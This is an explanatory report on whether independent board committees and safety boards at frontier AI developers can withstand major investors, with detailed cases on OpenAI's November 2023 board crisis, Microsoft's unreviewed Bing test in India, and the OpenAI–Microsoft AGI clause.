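# Do independent board committees limit major investors' influence over safety and release decisions at frontier AI companies?

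## How investors gain influence and what an independent committee can do about it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training these models takes more money and computing power than most developers can earn or build themselves, so they depend on a few very large investors or belong to a founder or parent company rich enough to fund them. Several developers have given outside directors, a board committee or a separate trust some say over safety and model releases. How much influence these overseers have when a large investor or founder disagrees with them depends on company law, on contracts that are mostly private, and on who picks the overseers.

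### Boards, committees and independent directors

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee a company. The directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve budgets and large deals, and owe legal duties to the company, but they do not run its daily business. Most boards give part of their work to committees, small groups of directors with a set task, such as checking the accounts.

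A committee has only the power its charter gives it. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the full board creates a committee and decides how much of its authority to delegate. Managers keep the final decision if the committee can only review and advise, but the committee gains that decision, at least on paper, if it can hold back a release until its members are satisfied. The same board can usually rewrite the charter or replace the members, so the committee keeps its power only as long as those who control the board allow it, unless a contract, a court order or a promise to a public authority prevents such changes.

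An independent director is a board member with no job at the company and no tie that stock-exchange rules treat as disqualifying. Nasdaq excludes executives, employees and anyone whose relationship with the company would interfere with independent judgement. But LawCast's *Nasdaq Board Independence Standards* explains that the company's own board decides whether a relationship would interfere. A friend of the founder, or someone who once invested alongside him, may still qualify.

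Directors also work part-time and know mostly what managers tell them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team inside the company that is independent of senior management, checks how well the company manages risk, and reports directly to the board. Banks and most listed companies already have such a team. Schuett thinks AI developers need one because dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without anyone expecting or noticing them, though he concedes that senior managers can capture the auditors. A committee can oversee model releases much better if the people who test a model report to it directly, and early enough to affect the launch date, than if it reads a summary by executives who want to launch.

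### How investors gain influence

A major investor, meaning a shareholder or financier large enough to sway decisions, does not need a majority of the votes. It may not need any. Much of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition and consumer-protection authority. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information on their partnerships, and its staff published the results in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The three investors are cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power, and FTC staff pointed out that all three also develop AI models of their own. The main routes to influence are these:

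- Votes. Whoever holds more than half of them can elect the whole board. Founders can keep that majority while raising money from others, as Google's did in 2012 with a plan to issue non-voting shares, which carry a claim on profits but no general vote.
- Seats on the board. An investor may name a director, or an observer who attends meetings without voting. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024.
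- Veto and consultation rights. Start-up investors commonly reserve a veto over a sale of the company. A weaker clause obliges the company only to ask or to give notice.
- Money paid in stages or on conditions. Google's 2023 agreement with Anthropic was for "up to" $2 billion, and a company that counts on the next payment has a reason to keep the payer content.
- Licences to the technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".
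- Computing power. Anthropic reportedly committed in 2023 to spend $4 billion over five years on Amazon's cloud.

FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. They also said investors had used these rights to differing degrees. The published version of their report names few of the parties and redacts some passages. It describes no investor veto over model releases, though the redacted passages could include one.

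One clause can still affect release decisions. In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its investor's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. Under such a clause, a committee could still hold a model back everywhere, but it could not easily have the developer release the model on its own service, watch how people use it, and only then offer it through other sellers.

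Investors also learn a great deal about the companies they fund. One cloud provider saw weekly revenue figures for its partner's models. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other, and a respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. An investor whose engineers work at the AI company may well know more about an upcoming model than an independent director who attends a few meetings a year.

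Investors also gain influence when a company would find it hard to leave their cloud. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still going on 17 months later. Staff also noted that a developer may have to stay with an investor's cloud if it wants further investment. A committee can vote to delay a launch, but it doesn't control whether the investor pays the next instalment or delivers scarce chips on time. By withholding or delaying either, the investor can hurt the whole company and give the other directors a reason to favour the launch, without overruling the committee.

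The FTC staff's findings establish that investors had means of pressure, but they do not show that any investor used them to hurry a release. The FTC was studying competition and gathered the companies' information only up to September 2024, and its staff disclaimed any formal legal or economic analysis.

### What the company's legal form adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. If shareholders sue them for giving up profit, they have a much better defence than an ordinary company's directors, because Delaware's statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, and if a person of sound judgement could have approved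 it.

That allows directors to put safety ahead of revenue but puts little pressure on them to do it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and under the Delaware statute the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, the threshold is $10 billion, so only the founders, the largest investors and perhaps a group of employees could sue. These are mostly the people against whom one would want to enforce the company's stated purpose. A member of the public harmed by a model has no claim under this statute, however plainly the directors ignored that purpose. State attorneys general can intervene by a separate legal route where a charity controls the company, as it does at OpenAI.

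Stock-exchange rules add less than one might expect when a founder holds the votes. Nasdaq treats a listed company as a controlled company if one person, group or other company has more than half of the votes for directors. Such companies are not rare: at the end of 2016, by a count in Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, 220 of the firms in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, had a single holder with more than half of the votes. The law firm Perkins Coie lists three requirements that a controlled company may skip:

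- a board on which independent directors are the majority;
- a pay committee of independent directors;
- the choice of board candidates by independent directors.

Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026) confirms that a controlled company must still have an audit committee of independent directors and hold executive sessions, where the independent directors meet without managers. The rules therefore require independence for checking the accounts but not for choosing directors. Neither set of rules requires a committee on AI safety, so a company that has one either chose to create it or promised someone it would.

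### Special committees and safety committees

The term "independent committee" can refer to two different bodies. A special committee is a temporary committee that a board sets up when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, for instance because he wants to sell the company another business he owns. A controlling shareholder has more than half of the votes or enough power to direct the company in practice. Directors without a stake in the deal then negotiate or reject it. Google formed such a committee to settle the terms of its 2012 share plan. A safety committee is a standing committee that oversees safety and security, sometimes with power to delay a release.

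The special committee works inside a well-developed legal system. Delaware judges may ask a controller to prove that the price and process were fair, but in the case law that Bebchuk and Hamdani describe, approval by a properly independent committee shifts the burden of proof to the shareholders who object. A controller who wants to buy out all the other shareholders needs approval from both the committee and a majority vote of those shareholders before the court will defer to the deal. In March 2025, Delaware's legislature changed the law so that a committee's approval alone can be enough for most other deals with a controller. Committee members therefore know that lawyers may later examine their work in detail. They can also hire a bank to estimate a fair price.

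A safety committee has almost none of the support that a special committee has when it negotiates a deal. The people it protects mostly own no shares, cannot vote and cannot sue over the decision, and no bank can value a harm that has not happened. Outside shareholders gain when a special committee holds out for a better price, so they will defend it, but they may lose along with the founder when a safety committee delays a profitable model. The safety committee can therefore face opposition from every owner of the company. Shareholders may sometimes support a delay, because a disaster would cost them heavily too, but the loss from a delay is immediate, while the disaster is only possible. A board's good record of bargaining over deals is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a release decision.

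### Why directors might not oppose the person who elects them

There is reason to doubt that independent directors will resist a controller even on price. The conventional worry, which Lin (2019) describes and then disputes in *Beyond Beholden*, is that directors feel bound to repay the controller's past favors or fear retaliation. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, compared the controller to an 800-pound gorilla who wants the rest of the bananas, and the independent directors to little chimpanzees. The corporate law professors Bebchuk and Hamdani emphasize elections. A controller's votes decide who joins the board, who stays and who leaves, so directors who want to stay have a reason to please him, and those who owe him their seats may feel grateful. Outside shareholders can neither reward nor dismiss directors. A director with no other tie to the controller therefore still has weak reasons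 to oppose him, even if the controller threatens no one.

Delaware's courts have accepted only part of this. In 2004 they held that Martha Stewart's control of 94 percent of her company's votes did not by itself create reasonable doubt about its directors' independence.

Reputation and professional conscience may lead independent directors to resist a controller, since many have other careers and do not want to be named in a court judgment. Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that such motives matter, and cite studies from Korea, India and elsewhere in which independent directors at controlled firms seem to have raised the value of the shares. But they argue that if conscience were enough, much of corporate law would be unnecessary. Courts also check whether directors described as independent really are. Delaware judges have refused to treat as independent a director who owned a plane together with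 the controller, and another who was paid for advising the company. The litigation over the fruit company Dole offers evidence both that outside directors can resist a controller and that he can put pressure on them. Outside directors there opposed a share buy-back that the controller wanted, and he threatened a director for it.

The third response is to let someone other than the controlling shareholder choose directors, as Bebchuk and Hamdani recommend for a few seats on each board. Italian companies must give at least one seat to a candidate of the minority shareholders. Israel requires two outside directors, gives minority shareholders a veto over their election, and lets the minority re-elect them against the controlling shareholder's wishes. Bebchuk and Hamdani helped design the Israeli system, so they are not neutral about it. Britain's 2014 rules required a majority of all shareholders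 and a majority of minority shareholders, but if the two votes conflicted, the company could hold an ordinary vote about three months later, which the controlling shareholder could win.

I think the argument about elections mostly applies to AI safety, but the remedies don't apply well. A director who depends on a founder for reappointment does so whether the board is deciding about a price or a model.

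Minority shareholders also want returns, so directors who answer to them have no special reason to protect the public. The courts, too, hear complaints from shareholders. Having people with no financial stake in the company appoint directors would address this problem, and the trust that elects a majority of Anthropic's board is based on that idea.

### Five questions, and the trouble with a clean record

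To compare arrangements as different as a trust, a charity's committee and a founder's hand-picked board, one can put the same five questions to each:

1. Who appoints the overseers, and who can remove them?
2. What do they see, and does it reach them without passing through the managers?
3. What can they stop: a release, the training of a model, a deal, or nothing?
4. Who can overrule them, or change the rules under which they work?
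5. Is there evidence that they ever changed a decision?

The list resembles a definition of control in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which requires that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and must answer for it if they fail to. The paper calls a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

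The fifth question is the hardest to answer. Overseers bind a company when they change a decision that its managers or a major investor would otherwise have made, in a way those people cannot easily undo. Establishing this requires knowing what the managers would have done otherwise. Suppose two companies each submit ten models to a safety committee in a year, and each committee approves all ten. At the first company, the managers expected hard questions and held three of the models back for more tests before submitting them. At the second, the committee members approve whatever they receive. Both public records show ten approvals and no vetoes, although only the first committee affected what its company did. Even a veto may leave no public trace, because companies have commercial reasons to keep a refusal quiet.

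A recorded veto can also be misleading, since managers lose nothing when a committee blocks a model they had already decided to postpone. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge rather than the number of vetoes. This measure is better, but it still leaves out models that managers fixed beforehand because they feared a challenge.

The two explanations predict different things over time. If managers fear their committee, their conduct should show signs of it: launch dates that slip after a bad test result, safeguards added between drafts of a plan, and models that never reach the committee. Outsiders sometimes learn of these signs through lawsuits, official inquiries or former employees. An outsider can learn almost nothing from a quiet year with harmless models. There are much stronger grounds for suspecting that a committee is passive if it stays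 silent through a serious incident while every launch goes ahead on schedule.

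## OpenAI in November 2023: the board removes the chief executive and Microsoft responds

On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday, the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him were leaving the board.

Outsiders know a good deal about those five days because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft for allegedly abandoning its charitable purpose. In April and May 2026 a jury in Oakland heard live or recorded testimony from most of the main figures. The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The trial evidence is still useful, but it has biases. Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents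 to support his case, as GeekWire pointed out, and nearly every witness had a reputation or an investment to defend.

### What the board could do and what it knew

In 2023 a nonprofit corporation governed all of OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary it had set up in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University. None of the three held shares in the company, according to OpenAI (2023). They made up only half of the board, so they needed at least one insider's vote to remove anyone.

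On paper, this board does well on most of the five questions. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody outside elected the directors or could vote them out. The board chose its own members, although management had some say in practice. Local News Matters (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk who served from 2020 to 2023, testified that Altman had invited her to join. Microsoft invested $13 billion over three deals, according to Nadella's testimony as reported in Piedmont Exedra (2026), but got neither a board seat nor a vote. It could veto what the contract called "Major Decisions". GeekWire's list of these decisions, which cites an internal OpenAI memo, includes changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution, but not the choice of a chief executive. McCauley told the court that she had understood the structure was built to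 resist pressure from investors.

The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive and, because the nonprofit governed the whole enterprise, forbid a release. But they could only block releases they knew about, and Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on social media. Altman called the launch a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded he had probably not emailed the directors about the release itself.

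OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to review risky models before release. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the board's approval, and that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the board reviewing it. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her the company's legal department thought a review was unnecessary. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

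By then executives were bringing complaints directly to the directors. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. It ran to 52 pages, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). According to some accounts cited in Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026), much of the material came from Murati.

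By McCauley's account, Altman had also interfered with the board's membership. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that after Toner co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner removed. McCauley said the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them. Publicly, the board said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work.

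### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the decision and told Murati that she would be interim chief executive, giving her less than a day to prepare. On Friday she phoned Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board informed Altman, according to GeekWire's reconstruction from the exhibits. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, quit within hours. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

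On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., with papers ready to file on Monday morning. Talks with the board went on through Sunday. D'Angelo tried to get his colleagues to agree to an arrangement, but Altman wrote to Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. The board then announced that it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and his team.

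Employees immediately wrote a letter threatening to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary, and more than 750 people, nearly the whole staff, eventually signed it. Murati's name came first. By early Monday Sutskever had signed too, three days after he had helped dismiss Altman. The remaining directors also met Anthropic, a rival developer, about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about it.

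The two sides settled on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. The software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

### How Microsoft had leverage without a vote

OpenAI consisted mainly of its models, the computers that ran them and several hundred people who knew how to build the next ones. Microsoft already had a licence to the models and owned the computers, since OpenAI then relied on it as its only cloud provider. Microsoft's hiring offer would have brought in the people as well. It could then have continued OpenAI's work under Altman, while the directors kept legal control of an almost empty organisation. Microsoft did not have to threaten to cut off computing power or hold back a payment, and GeekWire's account of the exhibits describes no such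 threat.

Microsoft's offer also reduced what employees would lose by resigning. OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares to outside investors, led by Thrive Capital, at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put this sale in doubt, which gave employees a financial reason to want him back, whatever they thought of his honesty. But they also stood to lose their unvested shares if they resigned, and Microsoft was ready to make up that loss. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged at trial an offer of up to $29 billion.

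Microsoft's contract may also have blocked the board's main alternative, a merger with Anthropic. The contract gave Microsoft a veto over mergers, so the directors probably needed its consent.

Microsoft also had a lot to lose. Nadella testified that it had taken on "a massive dependency" on OpenAI, and he called hiring the team "definitely not my preferred thing". He thought the worst outcome would be for Altman's people to go to a competitor. He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. This is plausible, since an open offer to hire everyone put pressure on the directors even without a demand.

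Microsoft's influence is easiest to see in the choice of new directors. On Tuesday Altman texted its executives to ask which candidates they could accept. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to competitors. Neither joined the board. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the following March. But Summers got a seat even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought him "too risky".

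Microsoft had no vote, but it helped to vet the people who would oversee its most important AI supplier. GeekWire describes the exchange as close to a "shadow veto", which is a little strong, given that Summers was appointed. Nadella also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a background in safety. According to GeekWire, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem.

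### Which pressure was decisive

Employees were already threatening to resign on Friday night, a day before Microsoft had a subsidiary for them to join. Sutskever said he reversed himself because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI. He did not know about Microsoft's plan at first because he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend, but by Monday he had signed a letter that mentioned it. Toner mentioned both the resignation threats and Microsoft's offer when she described the "chaotic" weekend, but Local News Matters does not report whether she thought one mattered more.

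The directors most probably gave way because they expected to lose the staff, and Microsoft's offer made that loss more likely. Nobody can establish whether the staff would have prevailed without the offer. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, and some signatories would probably have stayed if no job had been waiting. But Altman and Brockman could have founded their own company, and Murati feared that researchers would go to Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI. The evidence supports calling Microsoft's offer an important and perhaps necessary cause of the reversal, but not the only one.

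Outsiders know much less about what the other investors did. Those who planned to buy employee shares could have withdrawn, which would have hurt the staff, but Piedmont Exedra's account of Sutskever's testimony and Local News Matters' account of Toner's mention no pressure from them. The other investors also appear to have gained no board seats from the settlement, based on reports relayed in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023).

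### Whether the structure or the directors failed

On one reading, the board's formal independence failed here because the directors could not withstand the consequences of using it. They had the legal rights they needed to remove Altman, but their decision did not last a week. Sutskever's testimony supports this reading, since he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary" to save the company.

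Some evidence suggests that other directors would have accepted the loss of the company. In the night before the letter became public, Murati wrote to Altman that the board members "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Murati was not neutral by then, but the talks with Anthropic also suggest that the directors were willing to lose the company. A charity with a mission to make AI benefit humanity might reasonably prefer that to leaving its company in the wrong hands. But in this case the directors could expect almost no gain in safety, because the same people would have gone on building the same models at Microsoft, whose responsibility, as Nadella told the court, is to its shareholders.

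The competing explanation is that the directors prepared poorly. They gave their chosen interim chief executive less than a day's notice and their largest investor a few minutes. They published no example of what Altman had concealed. Nadella, who called the affair "amateur city", said he never got a specific explanation, even when he spoke with board members. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

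A later inquiry partly supports this criticism. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company. But WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement was accurate and that the dismissal was within the board's discretion. In the summary's words, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is a much weaker finding than that the directors were wrong to remove him.

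This review is limited evidence because OpenAI published only the summary, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, and because Altman and Microsoft had both discussed who should sit on the board that commissioned it. Zilis testified that the failure to tell the public what had really happened worried her most.

The summary also states that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. This can be consistent with Toner's testimony that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. The directors may not have thought any particular model was dangerous but still doubted that Altman would tell them if one was.

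Better preparation would probably have helped the board make Altman's removal last. A specific account of his conduct, or a successor committed to the decision, might have kept some of the staff on the board's side. Toner complained that Murati never told her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision. But Murati knew the directors' reasons better than almost anyone and still wanted Altman back. A better explanation would not have rescued the share sale or removed Microsoft's offer. Consulting Microsoft or opening a full inquiry would also have risked warning Altman, who had far more allies in the company than the directors did. Poor preparation explains much of why the board lost so quickly. Its vulnerability had more to do with OpenAI's structure, which gave the board full authority over the company but little control over the people and computers that made it valuable.

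The case is weaker evidence about release decisions because the board never ordered anyone to hold a model back. A month's delay to GPT-4 Turbo would have harmed Microsoft and the staff far less than Altman's departure, and 750 people probably would not have threatened to resign over it. A board might well win a smaller conflict like this if it heard about the launch in time.

Altman's supporters reversed the dismissal within five days, but some changes lasted. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024 and had to accept an investigation by directors who could have dismissed him. That month the board also set up an anonymous hotline so that employees and contractors could make complaints without going through management, and it later formed a safety committee. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo remained. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI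 at the time, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, Piedmont Exedra reported.

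## Microsoft's contractual rights over OpenAI's models

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and builds them into its own products. A committee of OpenAI's board can stop OpenAI from launching a model, but it cannot give orders to Microsoft. Once Microsoft has a copy of the model, it can launch a product that uses it, unless its contract with OpenAI requires it to wait as well.

Most of the contract is private. The fullest public account is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which read the agreements and many of the companies' internal documents. Under the first agreements, in 2019, Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising the technology the partnership produced. OpenAI gained a right to commercialise it in 2021, and by 2023 each company could sell products based on the models independently,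 subject to some restrictions. OpenAI decided which models to develop, while other arrangements helped Microsoft build the new technology into its software. At the companies' request, the CMA cut several sentences on how they may use the models, so the missing terms could include a duty to get safety approval before using them.

### The Bing test in India

In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

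Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024 (the NZ Herald also carried the article). He had heard that Microsoft did not get approval from the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. The board found out from reports that Bing was acting strangely, he said, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw replied that the India test had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft withdrew that denial and confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, according to the updated text reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024). Shaw now said that Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a test on a limited group of users.

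In the 2026 trial, Rosie Campbell supported Toner's testimony on this point, saying under oath that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported her concern that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Murati's evidence about a skipped review concerned a different case.

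Nobody now seriously disputes that the test happened without prior approval, but it is less clear what the reviewers did afterwards. Shaw had also said that a predecessor of the safety board reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology, in early 2023. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's complaint that nobody stopped the wider rollout. The reviewers may have examined the model properly and found it acceptable, or they may have gone along with a launch that Microsoft had already decided on. Because Shaw referred to a predecessor of the board, it is also unclear which rules applied in 2022, and whether Microsoft broke its contract or only ignored a custom. The trial did not settle these questions. The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reported that the jurors found Musk had waited too long to sue, so they did not need to decide how the companies had handled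 safety reviews.

OpenAI's staff warned Microsoft to move slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing because the model might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*. Microsoft launched anyway, and Bing gave such answers. If this report and Shaw's statement are right, Microsoft had formal approval for a launch that some of the model's developers thought premature.

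The India test was small and, by Campbell's account, not very dangerous, so it is weak evidence of harm. It is better evidence of the limits on what a review board can see. The board depended on the companies to submit their models, and when Microsoft did not, it learned about the test from complaints. Microsoft's press office also did not know at first which model Bing had used, or did not admit it.

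Microsoft and OpenAI apparently still have a joint safety board. In September 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described a board with staff from both companies that helps determine when models are safe to release, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026). Such a board could restrain Microsoft's launches, but it is not independent of the investor, because it lets employees of OpenAI's largest outside shareholder help judge OpenAI's launches. Smith's description does not make clear whether the board can stop a launch or only advise against it.

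### The AGI clause and how OpenAI gave it up

Microsoft's licence originally excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explained that this decision belonged to its board. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025). The board could therefore deny Microsoft access to OpenAI's most advanced technology without Microsoft's consent.

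The clause was a clumsy tool for overseeing releases. It depended on a system's capability, so the directors could not use it against a dangerous model that fell short of AGI. They would also have had to defend a declaration of AGI against an investor that stood to lose a great deal. In January 2023, according to testimony reported by GeekWire, Smith had projected a return of $92 billion on Microsoft's $13 billion. The clause was probably more useful as a threat in negotiations than as a safeguard.

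In October 2025, OpenAI gave up its sole power to decide whether it had reached AGI. At the time, it needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, and it could have lost as much as $10 billion if it did not finish by the end of the year, according to the news article *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. In 2024, OpenAI had told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the proposed restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA regarded Microsoft's veto over the restructuring as an ordinary financial protection for investors, but thought that Microsoft's possible use of it was consistent with a high degree of influence. Microsoft seems to have used that veto to limit what OpenAI's board could decide about AGI.

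OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the new terms in a joint statement. Microsoft's stake was about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion, counting all securities that can convert into shares. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but the companies did not announce who would appoint the panel or what definition of AGI it would use. They changed the terms again on 27 April 2026, in a statement that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both published. The table compares these two statements with the CMA's description of the 2023 agreement.

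| | 2023 agreement | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, if the expert panel agrees | No mention |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, but without AGI; contract ends in 2030 | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Not public | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No mention |
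| Where OpenAI may sell | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Access for software developers only on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Terms mostly private | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |

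The panel was important for only about six months. Under the 2025 terms, its verdict would have ended OpenAI's payments, Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive right to serve software developers. The 2026 amendment removed both kinds of exclusivity and set a fixed end date for the payments. Even in 2025, Microsoft's access to finished models did not depend on the panel, because the companies had already extended that access to models built after AGI.

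Research methods are the main exception. If the 2025 clause on them is still in force, a verdict before 2030 would end Microsoft's access early. The companies included models intended only for research or internal use in this category. This matters to a safety committee because Microsoft might still have access until 2030 to a model that OpenAI decides never to release. After that, access would depend largely on whether a model that a committee has blocked counts under the contract as "internal" or as a product that OpenAI has not yet launched. The published terms do not make this clear.

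The 2025 statement's only explicit safety condition on Microsoft's licence is that its rights to models built after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails". This may leave OpenAI's committee with considerable power over Microsoft's use of those models if the committee decides what is appropriate, but it adds little to what Microsoft would do anyway if Microsoft decides. The statement also limited the computing power Microsoft could use to build models towards AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declares AGI. These limits far exceeded the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they were unlikely to slow Microsoft soon. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners, and no committee at OpenAI would oversee that work.

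### Seven months as an observer

Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let it appoint a voting director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement no longer included this right. After Altman's dismissal, Microsoft obtained the right to appoint a non-voting observer in December 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024.

An observer can usually attend meetings, read the board's papers and ask questions. This access can alert an investor to a planned delay early enough to object privately before the directors vote. But boards commonly reserve the right to ask observers to leave during confidential discussions. Microsoft's observer could have warned the company of another dismissal but had no power to prevent it.

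Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because it had confidence in OpenAI's direction, the Dutch technology site Tweakers reported. Apple reportedly dropped its plan to take a similar seat, and OpenAI planned regular meetings to inform partners such as Microsoft and Apple. The CMA had been looking into the partnership for seven months by then, which may have made Microsoft less willing to keep the seat. The CMA found that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers anyway, so Microsoft probably lost little information by giving up the seat.

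### The UK decision: influence but not control

British merger law distinguishes three levels of power over another company. An investor with material influence can affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals, but cannot determine it. An investor with de facto control can determine policy in practice, and one with a controlling interest has full legal control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that moves an investor up a level. It opened its inquiry in December 2023 because Microsoft's part in Altman's return to OpenAI suggested that Microsoft might have moved from material influence to control.

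Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The concession carried little risk, because too much time had passed for the CMA to review the 2019 deal. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had material influence. In September 2024 it reversed its position and described how Microsoft could influence five critical inputs, with examples of when it had done so. OpenAI was planning its restructuring by then and may have hoped that pressure from a regulator would weaken Microsoft's bargaining position, so its later account deserves some caution too.

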